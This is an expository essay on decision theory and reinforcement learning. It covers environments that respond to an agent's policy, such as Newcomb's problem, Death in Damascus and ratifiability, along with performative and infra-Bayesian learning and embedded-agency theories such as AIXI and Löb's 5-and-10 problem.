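The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

In the version by Bell and colleagues, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action the agent will draw from it. If $p$ is the agent's probability of one-boxing (taking only the opaque box), the opaque box is full with probability $p$. One-boxing therefore earns $10p$ on average and two-boxing earns $5+10p$. The expected return of the policy is

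$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p.$$

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to always one-box, which returns 10, but two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing in every row of the table. A Q-learner that keeps trying both actions will therefore learn to two-box more often, which moves it down the table and lowers its reward. The only policy it can settle on is always two-boxing, which earns 5. Its estimates of the two actions' values can be accurate throughout, but they don't include the policy's effect on the contents of the box.

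The usual policy-gradient formula fails here for a related reason. Its derivation drops the environment's terms on the assumption that they don't depend on $\theta$, but here they do, through $p$. The formula gives a slope of $-5$ with respect to $p$, which is the difference between the two actions. It omits the value of a fuller box, which adds 10 and makes the true slope 5. An agent that uses the formula therefore moves $p$ in the wrong direction. Bell and colleagues restrict their analysis to algorithms that learn action values, such as Q-learning, and leave policy gradients to later work.

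The result depends on whether the predictor foresees the agent's action or knows only its policy. In most versions of the story, it foresees the action with some fixed accuracy, and Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP can describe this. With an accuracy of 90 per cent, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 6, whatever the agent's policy. A Q-learner would learn to one-box, because the box's contents now vary with the agent's action. They think a predictor that knows only the policy is more realistic for AI systems. Someone who has read a program can know its action probabilities without knowing which random numbers it will draw.

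### Death in Damascus

In the 1970s, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed another problem, in which Death will come for a man tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. The man can choose where to be, but Death has already picked the city where it expects to find him.

Bell and colleagues give the man a reward of 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. If he stays in Damascus with probability $d$, Death goes there with the same probability. Staying earns $10(1-d)$ on average and fleeing earns $10d$, so the policy earns

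$$d\cdot10(1-d)+(1-d)\cdot10d=20\,d(1-d).$$

This is 0 if he always makes the same choice and reaches its maximum of 5 when he tosses a fair coin. An MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but here the only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin.

### The policies a learner can settle on

A policy is ratifiable if the agent has no reason to depart from it, given how the environment responds to it. The action value $q_\pi(a\mid s)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the environment responds to policy $\pi$ and the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards. The policy $\pi$ is strongly ratifiable if every action it might take in a state has the highest $q_\pi$ in that state.

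Only two-boxing meets this condition in Newcomb's problem, and only the fair coin toss meets it in Death in Damascus. The table also includes two games against an opponent that uses the same action probabilities as the agent. In the coordination game, both players earn 2 if they both choose the first option, 1 if they both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10.

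| Problem | Best possible return | Return of the strongly ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 10 | 5 |
| Death in Damascus | 5 | 5 |
| Coordination game | 2 | 2, 1 or 0.67 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | 0 | $-3$ |

In the last game, an agent that always plays rock always draws. This policy isn't ratifiable, because paper would win. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each option a third of the time, and it has the lowest expected return of any policy.

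Bell and colleagues prove that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies. Their theorem has two conditions. In the long run, the learner must almost always take the action with the highest estimated value, and if its policy converges, its estimates must converge to the true values for that policy. Q-learning meets the second condition in environments that respond continuously to the policy, if it keeps trying every action and uses suitable step sizes.

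The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy converges to one that still takes some action $a'$ with positive probability, although another action is better by an amount $g$. The estimates converge to the true values, so the estimate for $a'$ eventually stays at least $g/2$ below the estimate for the better action. From then on, the probability of taking $a'$ falls to zero, which contradicts the assumption.

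A learner that stops exploring can converge to a wider range of policies, because it may never correct its estimates for actions it no longer tries. It can converge to any policy whose chosen actions all have the same value, a condition called weak ratifiability. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, a learner could therefore do better if it stopped taking both boxes early on.

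Every environment that responds continuously has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. To prove this, Bell and colleagues take any policy, freeze the environment's response to it and find the optimal policies in the resulting MDP. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some policy is optimal in the MDP obtained by freezing the response to that same policy. However, a learner may not find such a policy.

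### Learners that never settle

In Death in Damascus, a Q-learner that explores only by occasional random choices can't converge if it never stops exploring, because the only ratifiable policy is a fair coin toss and the learner always strongly favours one city. It keeps switching its favourite, so it might spend half its days in each city, as the optimal policy does. It would still nearly always die, because Death knows which city it currently favours. If it visits the less favoured city 1 per cent of the time, it earns about 0.2 instead of the optimal policy's 5.

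A softmax learner changes its probabilities more smoothly. It takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$, where the temperature $\beta$ falls over time so that the best action gradually dominates. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem, the Repellor Problem, in which even this learner never converges. It has three actions, and the expected reward for action $i$ is

$$\pi(a_{i+1})+8788\,\pi(a_i)\prod_j\left(\pi(a_j)-\tfrac14\right),$$

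where action 1 follows action 3 and the second term counts only while every action has a probability of at least 1/4. The only ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of 1/3. Close to that policy, though, the most likely action earns the most. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the rewards are about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01, so the learner favours the first action even more and moves away from 1/3. Farther out, only the first term remains, and each action's reward is the probability of the next action. The learner then chases its own past choices in a circle. The theorem says that the policy has probability zero of converging.

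In one variant of Death in Damascus, dying in Aleppo still earns 5, and the optimal policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to flee to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Bell and colleagues ran softmax learners on this variant for 5,000 steps with different cooling schedules, using at least 20,000 runs for each schedule. The learners reliably found the optimal policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, however, five softmax runs showed no sign of settling. Five runs of a learner that explored 1 per cent of the time kept cycling between the options, with each cycle longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that softmax learners never converge in this game.

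### Should a rational agent be ratifiable?

Philosophers had debated ratifiability for decades before anyone applied it to Q-learning. Richard Jeffrey introduced it as the rule that a rational agent should choose an act that still looks best once the agent takes into account having decided on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* describes the dispute between causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it brings about, and their critics. In Newcomb's problem, causal theorists favor taking both boxes because the boxes are already filled, so taking both brings in an extra $1,000. Critics reply that people who take only one box end up richer, and causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational people.

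The entry describes a way to reconcile the two sides. It may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, even if one-boxing is irrational at the moment of choice. This closely matches the difference between choosing a policy and choosing an action. An engineer who wants a high return and picks a policy before the environment responds to it should pick one that one-boxes. Ratifiability is therefore a poor goal for the engineer, whichever side is right about the individual act.

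It can also be a poor guide to individual acts. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz adapts a case from Brian Skyrms in which an agent can open a black box, open a white box, or open neither and receive one cent. A predictor fills the boxes according to what it expects the agent to do. If it expects the agent to open the black box, it puts $2 in that box and $1,000,000 in the white one. If it expects the agent to open the white box, it puts $1 in that box and $1,000 in the black one. If it expects the agent to open neither, it leaves both empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable act, because one cent beats an empty box. But opening either box would have guaranteed at least a dollar.

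Schwarz offers a partial defence. If remaining undecided between the boxes counts as an option, it is ratifiable too, and an agent limited to ratifiable options can choose it over the one cent. Schwarz isn't entirely convinced, since someone could penalise indecision. The agent also earns far less than it could if the predictor knows its probabilities but not its choice. The ratifiable mixture opens the white box about 99.9 per cent of the time and earns about $999 on average, while choosing by a fair coin toss earns about $250,000.

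### Learning from whole policies

Performative reinforcement learning, introduced by Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic in a 2022 paper of the same name, also studies environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy in use. It distinguishes two goals. A performatively stable policy is optimal in the MDP it brings about, which is essentially the same as being ratifiable. A performatively optimal policy has the highest return after the environment has responded. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes that a performatively optimal policy need not be stable.

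A natural approach is to deploy a policy, wait for the environment to respond, train a new policy for the changed environment and repeat. Mandal and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure converges to a stable policy under certain conditions on how the dynamics respond. In Newcomb's problem, the procedure would settle on two-boxing, the wrong answer, after one round, because two-boxing is best once the box's contents are fixed, whatever the initial policy was.

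*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) removes the conditions on the environment by drawing a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. An algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards better actions produces a mixture that passes a local test of stability, even if the environment responds abruptly. The test checks whether other actions would be better in the states that the current policies visit, so it can miss a better policy that would mostly visit other states. Mandal gives an example where some mixture passes the local test but every mixture fails the full one. The two tests coincide in problems with only one state, such as the Repellor Problem, where the policies may keep changing while the mixture of all policies used so far becomes stable.

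Reaching the optimal policy requires comparing policies instead of actions. Chen and Huang (2025) estimate the gradient by trying slightly different policies and comparing their returns in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. In Newcomb's problem, a learner using this method would find that one-boxing 50 per cent of the time earns 7.5 and one-boxing 60 per cent of the time earns 8, so it would one-box more often. If the action is the choice of $p$, the probability of one-boxing, the problem is an ordinary one-step MDP with a reward of $5+5p$.

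Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm gets close to the optimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and every state to receive enough visits. The objective also includes a bonus for random behaviour, which must be large enough to outweigh the environment's response to the policy. A stronger response requires a larger bonus, and the guaranteed optimum then depends less on the original reward.

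### Other learners in the environment

Policy-dependent environments are most common where there are other agents, but another agent doesn't always make an environment policy-dependent. An opponent that learns only from the courier's past actions, like the gatekeeper with the log, fits a history-based model. An opponent that has met many copies of the courier can respond to the courier's policy before the courier acts. Drivers do this when they cut off a new self-driving car because they have met others like it.

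Bell and colleagues note that game theory covers some of these cases. If an agent plays a symmetric game against a copy of itself, its policy is ratifiable exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by changing alone. Their model doesn't assume that the other side responds rationally, which matters because few drivers reason well about rare crashes.

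Most single-agent algorithms treat other agents as part of the environment. Suppose a rival also drives to the shop, and the courier's chance of reaching it by the river road drops from 0.8 to 0.5 when both take that road. The courier's chance is 0.74 if the rival takes the river road 20 per cent of the time, and falls to 0.53 if the rival learns to take it 90 per cent of the time. The courier's transition probabilities have then changed even though the rules of the game are the same. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, says that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct if their policies are fixed and incorrect if they are all learning at once.

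In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) sort algorithms by how they deal with opponents whose behaviour changes. The simplest ignore the changes and treat them as noise. Others discard old experience, prepare for particular kinds of opponent, or learn a model of the opponent. The most sophisticated allow that the opponent may be modelling them too. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also note that ordinary regret is an unsuitable measure when opponents adapt, so researchers developed alternatives such as policy regret.

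*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) studies how long what an agent has learned remains useful when the other agents keep learning. It considers agents whose policies change only between episodes. Averaging over the other agents' actions then gives an exact MDP for each episode, and the MDP drifts as those agents learn. The paper tracks patterns that appear in most successful runs, such as finding a key before reaching a door. A pattern counts as surviving while the share of successful runs that contain it stays above a chosen threshold.

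Let $m$ be the pattern's initial margin above the threshold, $p_0$ the initial chance of success, and $k$ the number of steps in an episode. If each update changes the other agents' action probabilities by at most $\Delta$ (in total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of actions), the pattern survives for at least

$$\left\lfloor\frac{m\,p_0}{k\,\Delta}\right\rfloor$$

updates. Since $\Delta$ is proportional to the other agents' learning rate, halving that rate roughly doubles the guaranteed lifetime. Suppose a pattern appears in 95 per cent of successes, the threshold is 80 per cent, half of all runs succeed and a run has ten steps. If each update shifts the probabilities by at most 0.001, the guarantee lasts seven updates.

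The pattern may last much longer, or forever if the others stop learning. When their learning keeps making the pattern rarer, Malenfant proves that its lifetime is inversely proportional to their learning rate, and exact calculations in a small corridor game match this almost perfectly. But a surviving pattern may no longer be useful. For example, every successful run may still include finding the key even if the agent's old way of getting to it no longer works.

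Malenfant also tested whether the decline of a pattern can warn of failure. In a control task with 64 runs and no other learners, switching strategy when the pattern declined earned an average reward of 0.994, compared with 0.458 for switching when returns fell. In a foraging game with other learners, the measure chosen in advance predicted failure less well than falling returns did. A different measure did better in all eight pairings of agents, but it was chosen afterwards, so the evidence that the warning works with other learners is still tentative.

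### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and others, is meant for agents that can't assume their models include the true environment. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over all the environments it considers, but an infra-Bayesian agent can also keep a set of environments without assigning them probabilities. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected return across the set is highest.

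Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built such an agent for problems with a single state. Their version of Newcomb's problem has 10 or nothing in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one. The predictor's accuracy, $\alpha$, ranges from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability $(2\alpha-1)p+(1-\alpha)$, and the expected return is

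$$11-10\alpha+(20\alpha-11)\,p.$$

One-boxing is therefore better when the accuracy is above 0.55, and two-boxing is better when it is below. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns 9 and always two-boxing earns 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent also found the optimal policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

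Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it calculated the return of each policy on a list of candidates. No learning was involved. There was only one possible environment, so each policy's worst-case return was its return in that environment. The agent succeeded because it compared policies, which an ordinary agent with the same information could also have done.

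Worst-case reasoning did matter in a test with two slot machines. One paid out with a probability of 0.3 and the other with a probability of 0.7, but the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent didn't. The table shows regret relative to an agent that knows the true world.

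| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 0.65 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 0.015 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. When most worlds were safe, its caution led to about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent had.

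The experiments don't test whether an infra-Bayesian agent can learn how an environment responds to its policy, because the slot machines don't respond to the policy and in Newcomb's problem the agent knows the response in advance. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* provides some of the theory for that case, with a generalised POMDP for agents that face Newcomb's problem repeatedly.

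## Agents that are part of their environment

A gatekeeper who has read the courier's program can respond to $\theta$ but can't change it. The courier also always has its next action ready in time, however hard that action is to work out. Every formulation so far keeps the agent in a box of its own, even when its policy can use the whole history, and so makes three assumptions:

- The agent's computation takes no time in the world.
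- Nothing outside the agent can alter its memory or code, except by sending observations that the agent processes in its own way.
- The agent doesn't need to appear in its own model of the world.

A real robot violates all of these assumptions because its processor and wheels share a battery, a voltage spike can change the stored value of $\theta$, and a complete model of the town would include the robot.

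Time spent thinking can greatly reduce an agent's return. Suppose the courier stands at the depot for ten steps while it calculates which road is better. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delay cuts its return from 3.79 to 1.32. A courier that instead tosses a coin on every trip gets a return of 2.37, so calculating is better only if it takes four steps or fewer. The modeller could add "keep thinking" to the list of actions, but then something has to decide when to stop thinking, and in the model that decision takes no time.

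An embedded agent is part of its environment, and the environment's dynamics run it. Orseau and Ring (2012) warn in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent may take large risks if it doesn't recognise that something outside it could alter its memory or the computer it runs on.

### AIXI and its list of worlds

The clearest example of an agent in a separate box is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to shorter programs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step $k$ as

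$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\left[r_k+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum is over every program $q$ that, when run on a universal computer $U$, would produce a given sequence of observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in response to the agent's actions. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. The rest of the formula is ordinary planning up to a final step $m$, with a maximum wherever the agent acts and a weighted sum wherever the environment responds.

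AIXI can predict well even if the true world isn't on its list. Over an endless run, its total prediction loss exceeds that of any program on the list by at most a fixed amount, such as 100 bits for a 100-bit program. But the known guarantees about its rewards hold only if the true world is on the list.

AIXI's list of possible environments includes none that contain another AIXI. A program can approximate the probabilities AIXI uses from below, by running more and more candidate programs and adding up the weights of those that fit. But to choose an action, AIXI must also determine which of several expected rewards is largest. The estimates can keep shifting as more programs produce output, so a computer may never be able to confirm their order. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as harder to compute than any environment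 it considers. If two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each is in an environment that it ruled out from the start.

This means that the theorems about learning don't apply to them, but it doesn't prove that they would play badly. A cut-down AIXI that runs on a real computer is itself a program, so the ideal AIXI could consider worlds that contain it. But the cut-down version would have a similar problem with worlds that contain itself, because simulating such a world takes at least as much computation as it has.

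### Choosing from inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can imagine pressing any button and work out what the game would do. Their second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She may have no clear input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, can think about and modify herself, and is made of the same kind of material as everything else. Her choice is itself a fact about the world, and she will take only one of her possible actions.

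Their main example of why this matters is an agent that can take either 5 or 10 dollars and knows its own source code. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get $x$, and if I take 10, I get $y$", with $x$ larger than $y$. It takes 5 if it finds one and 10 otherwise. The agent receives whatever amount it takes, so taking 10 is better. Yet if it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes 5.

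To see why, let $P$ be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". Suppose a proof of $P$ exists and the agent finds it. The agent then takes 5 and gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem says that whenever a formal system can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the smaller amount.

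Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem. If an agent is certain it won't take 10, it can't calculate what it would get by taking it, because the calculation would divide zero by zero.

One objection is that real agents are always somewhat uncertain about themselves, since hardware can fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this uncertainty makes the calculation possible but not sensible. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then expect turning right to end in disaster, because it would do so only if it were damaged. If it turns left only for that reason, its reasoning is flawed.

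A better objection is that a Q-learner that occasionally tries each action would soon learn that 10 is more than 5, without proving anything about itself. Demski and Garrabrant accept that exploration often works, provided the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Their counterexample is an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may overlook a theft that happens only as a rare random experiment, so the agent could conclude from its experiments that stealing is worthwhile. But an agent with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job. This is the same failure as in Newcomb's problem, where the value of an action differs from the value of a policy of taking it.

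A reader might also object that anyone looking at the problem from outside can see the right answer. Demski and Garrabrant say this is because the outsider has already divided the world into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, which is most of the work of solving the problem. They don't expect intelligent machines to have trouble picking up 10 dollars. They mean the example to show that we lack an account of what "would have happened" means for an agent that models itself.

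An agent is too small to hold a complete, detailed model of a world that includes it, but it might still know the laws of that world. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, for example, are short. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and all cells update at once. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. An agent in such a world could know the rules and the starting position and still be unable to work out most of what follows. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this limitation and call it logical uncertainty. Bayes' rule doesn't cover it, because an ideal Bayesian knows every consequence of its beliefs.

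### Putting AIXI on its own list

Wyeth and Hutter point out that researchers usually assumed, without proof, that AIXI couldn't be embedded. They study the most direct attempt to embed it, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the same kind of prediction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program might have produced both.

The test world copies the agent's last action and returns it as the percept. For certain endless sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably sure of the next percept, even though it is easy to predict. But no program could produce such a sequence, and joint AIXI might never produce one either. The failure also disappears for deterministic worlds if the predictor's probabilities always add up to 1. They can fall short because some programs stop producing output. Whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice is still an open question,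 so the paper supports the usual suspicion less than its title suggests.

Another approach changes the list by using a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the same oracle. For example, it can answer whether such a program outputs 1 with a probability above one half. A program could ask the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle avoids a contradiction in this case by answering at random. If it gives each answer with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong.

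An AIXI with access to such an oracle can consider worlds that contain other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think researchers may have underrated this solution. An ordinary program can guess such an oracle's answers, and its guesses eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they have. Reflective AIXI removes the assumption that the agent can be left out of its own model. But it still relies on unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation, so the assumption that thinking takes no time remains.

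### When the environment computes the next agent

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are in the environment, but a separate computer still runs the code. At each step, the agent outputs an action and proposes its next program. The environment returns an observation and the program that the agent will actually run, which may differ from the proposal. Because the environment can write any information directly into the agent's memory, the next agent can serve as the observation, and a separate one is unnecessary.

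When the environment can read the agent's code, no agent can match every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that checks for its code and always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. In the separated model, the environment responds only to the history, so it couldn't do this to two agents that had acted in the same way.

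In the second stage, the environment also runs the code. Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's program and memory at step $t$, and let $\rho$ give the probability of each next program after the sequence so far. The value of that sequence is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\right].$$

The utility function $u$ scores the sequence from 0 to 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1 over time. The best agent is the starting program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among those no longer than a fixed number of bits. Without that limit, the best starting program might be infinitely long.

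The value function for an MDP has one probability at each step for the agent's action and another for the environment's response, whereas here there is only $\rho$. The courier's ten steps of calculation need no special treatment, because the environment takes ten steps to run that part of the program. Damage and repair need none either, because they are also changes from one program to the next.

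Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with an agent in the Game of Life. With a limit of 100 bits, the designer could set the cells in a 10-by-10 block, and the rest of the grid could start in any state. Some cells in the block form the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 at every step where the heart's pattern is intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy it. The best starting block is the one whose heart survives longest on average. If the block is large enough, the agent may have to learn to avoid gliders.

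The formula doesn't specify much. Orseau and Ring say that we know far too little about $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in. The designer has to supply $u$, and the agent doesn't need to represent it. The formula also doesn't define which part of the world is the agent after the first step. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and $\pi_t$ may cover the whole grid. Orseau and Ring say their framework lets people ask what an agent is and what it means for one to die.

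It also doesn't represent the agent's choices. The only maximum is over $\pi_1$, and everything after that follows from the environment's dynamics. Orseau and Ring say that only those who write the first program exercise "genuine choice", and add that these programmers are part of the environment too. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory therefore needs a superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and picks an agent to put into it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can say much about intelligence. Orseau and Ring concede that, for narrow tasks, hiding the loop of actions and observations makes it harder to reason about what an agent does.

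Their approach avoids self-reference by scoring every candidate from outside, but an agent that redesigns itself can't do this. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on self-modifying agents in this setting. In one model based on formal logic, they found that a naive agent can put off an important task forever. Each day it trusts its future self to do the task, so it sees no need to act now, and its future self reasons the same way.

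### An automaton inside a larger computation

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) keep the idea that the environment runs the agent but recover the boundary between the two. They aim to explain why an agent might need to keep learning however large it is, without assuming that it is small.

Their environment is a Markov process that is universal, meaning it can run any algorithm, and local, meaning the next value of each cell depends only on nearby cells, by the same rule everywhere. In the Game of Life, which has both properties, the next value of a cell depends on its current value and those of its 8 neighbours. Its value two steps ahead depends on its current value and those of the 24 cells around it.

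The same applies to larger regions. To predict a 10-by-10 block one step ahead, an observer needs to know the block and the ring of 44 cells around it. To predict it five steps ahead without looking again, the observer needs to know the block and the 300 cells around it. Lewandowski and colleagues call these surrounding cells the boundary, and write $b^k(\Theta)$ for the boundary needed to predict the cells $\Theta$ over $k$ steps.

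An embedded agent is an automaton within this process. It has input cells $X$, output cells $Y$ and internal cells $\Theta$. Writing $x$, $y$ and $\theta$ for their contents, the automaton works by two rules:

$$y=\pi(x;\theta),\qquad \theta'=u(x;\theta).$$

The output rule $\pi$ is the policy, and the update rule $u$ is the learning rule. Both are consequences of the environment's own rule, applied to the cells that make up the agent. The separation between agent and environment holds if, for some number of steps $k$,

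$$b^k(\Theta)=X.$$

The input cells must be exactly the cells that can influence the agent's internal state during one agent step, which may span several environment steps. Suppose the designer of a block counts only the cells along its top edge as input. A glider arriving from the left would then change the internal state without passing through any input cell, and $u$ would no longer describe what happens.

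Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the condition holds, the agent faces a POMDP. The hidden state is the whole grid, the observations are the contents of the input cells, and the actions are the contents of the output cells. The agent is equivalent to a policy with memory. The standard separation between agent and environment is therefore a special case of the embedded view, with learning now inside the agent.

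Every finite region in the Game of Life, including an empty one, has a boundary of this kind, so the theorem doesn't identify which regions should count as agents. It also doesn't protect the agent's code. A glider that wrecks the automaton enters through the input cells, so it is an observation in the model, and $u$ returns the wrecked automaton as the next internal state.

The grid's rule and the current cells determine the output, as they determine everything else. But the model still gives a clear meaning to "what would happen if the agent did something else", because we can change the output cells by hand and run the rule forward. The result is a grid that the automaton would never have produced, so this is an outsider's calculation, like Alexei's. It doesn't explain how the automaton could make that calculation itself.

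### Always smaller than the world

An embedded automaton occupies finitely many cells of an infinite grid. A block of ten binary cells has 1,024 possible states. If its input never changes, the block must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat, so it can't produce a pattern with a longer period. Adding cells raises this maximum period, but it stays finite. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that for every embedded agent there is some behaviour it can't produce.

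This derives the main premise of the big world hypothesis from the agent's position inside the world. But the agent may not need the behaviour it can't produce. For example, a courier choosing between two roads that never change needs only one bit to remember which is better, however large the universe is. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore also have to choose a suitable objective to get a problem in which every agent benefits from more capacity.

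They call it interactivity. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $K(x\mid y)$ the length of the shortest one that does so when given $y$. The interactivity of an agent over the next $T$ steps is

$$I_T=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past}),$$

where "past" and "future" are sequences of the agent's inputs and outputs. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because its future is already simple. An agent that acts on coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. The objective doesn't have to include any reward.

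Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible interactivity grows with the agent's capacity. They also argue that an agent is suboptimal if it stops learning, but for an automaton they take this to mean that its internal state stops changing, which is a weak sense of learning. Consider an automaton that stores 1,000 random bits and outputs them in a loop, using a counter to keep its place. Its next 1,000 outputs are complex, but one earlier round of the loop is enough to predict them, so its interactivity is nearly 1,000 bits. Its internal state keeps changing as the counter advances, but it learns nothing new.

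The practical version of the objective excludes this case. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction error. The agent has a predictor of its own discounted future inputs and outputs. They compare two copies of the predictor along the agent's planned behaviour, one with frozen weights and one that keeps learning:

$$\hat I_T\approx\sum_k\left(\delta_k^2(\text{frozen})-\delta_k^2(\text{learning})\right).$$

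Here $\delta_k$ is the prediction error at step $k$. If the frozen copy's squared errors add up to 10 and the learning copy's add up to 4, the agent scores 6. It scores highest by seeking out behaviour it can't yet predict but can quickly learn to predict. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are the same and the score is zero. So the result that an agent must never stop learning holds at any capacity, but mainly because the objective rewards learning directly.

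The experiments use an agent with no external environment. Its only input is its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and from this it chooses its next action. The predictor is linear. The policy is a network of up to four layers, either linear or with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. At each step, the agent plans ten actions ahead and adjusts its policy to increase its interactivity.

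The deep linear networks kept up their interactivity, but the ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed. The linear policy learned to produce a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could follow the wave for a while, but only a predictor that kept learning could follow it throughout. The ReLU policy produced no predictable pattern. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot.

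This result is a useful warning that larger standard networks may not be better at continual adaptation, but it is weaker evidence about linear and nonlinear networks in general. To improve the policy, the algorithm must differentiate through ten planned steps of a four-layer network, which is like training a network with 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability could partly explain the difference. The linear predictor may also have favoured linear policies. Since the agent had no surroundings, the test covered the objective but not what an agent gains or loses by being part of a larger world.

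### Predicting one's own actions

An embedded agent may share its world with others like it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues study what such an agent should conclude from its own behaviour. They replace the list of possible environments with a list of possible universes. Each universe $\lambda$ assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent is uncertain about itself in the same way as it is about everything else.

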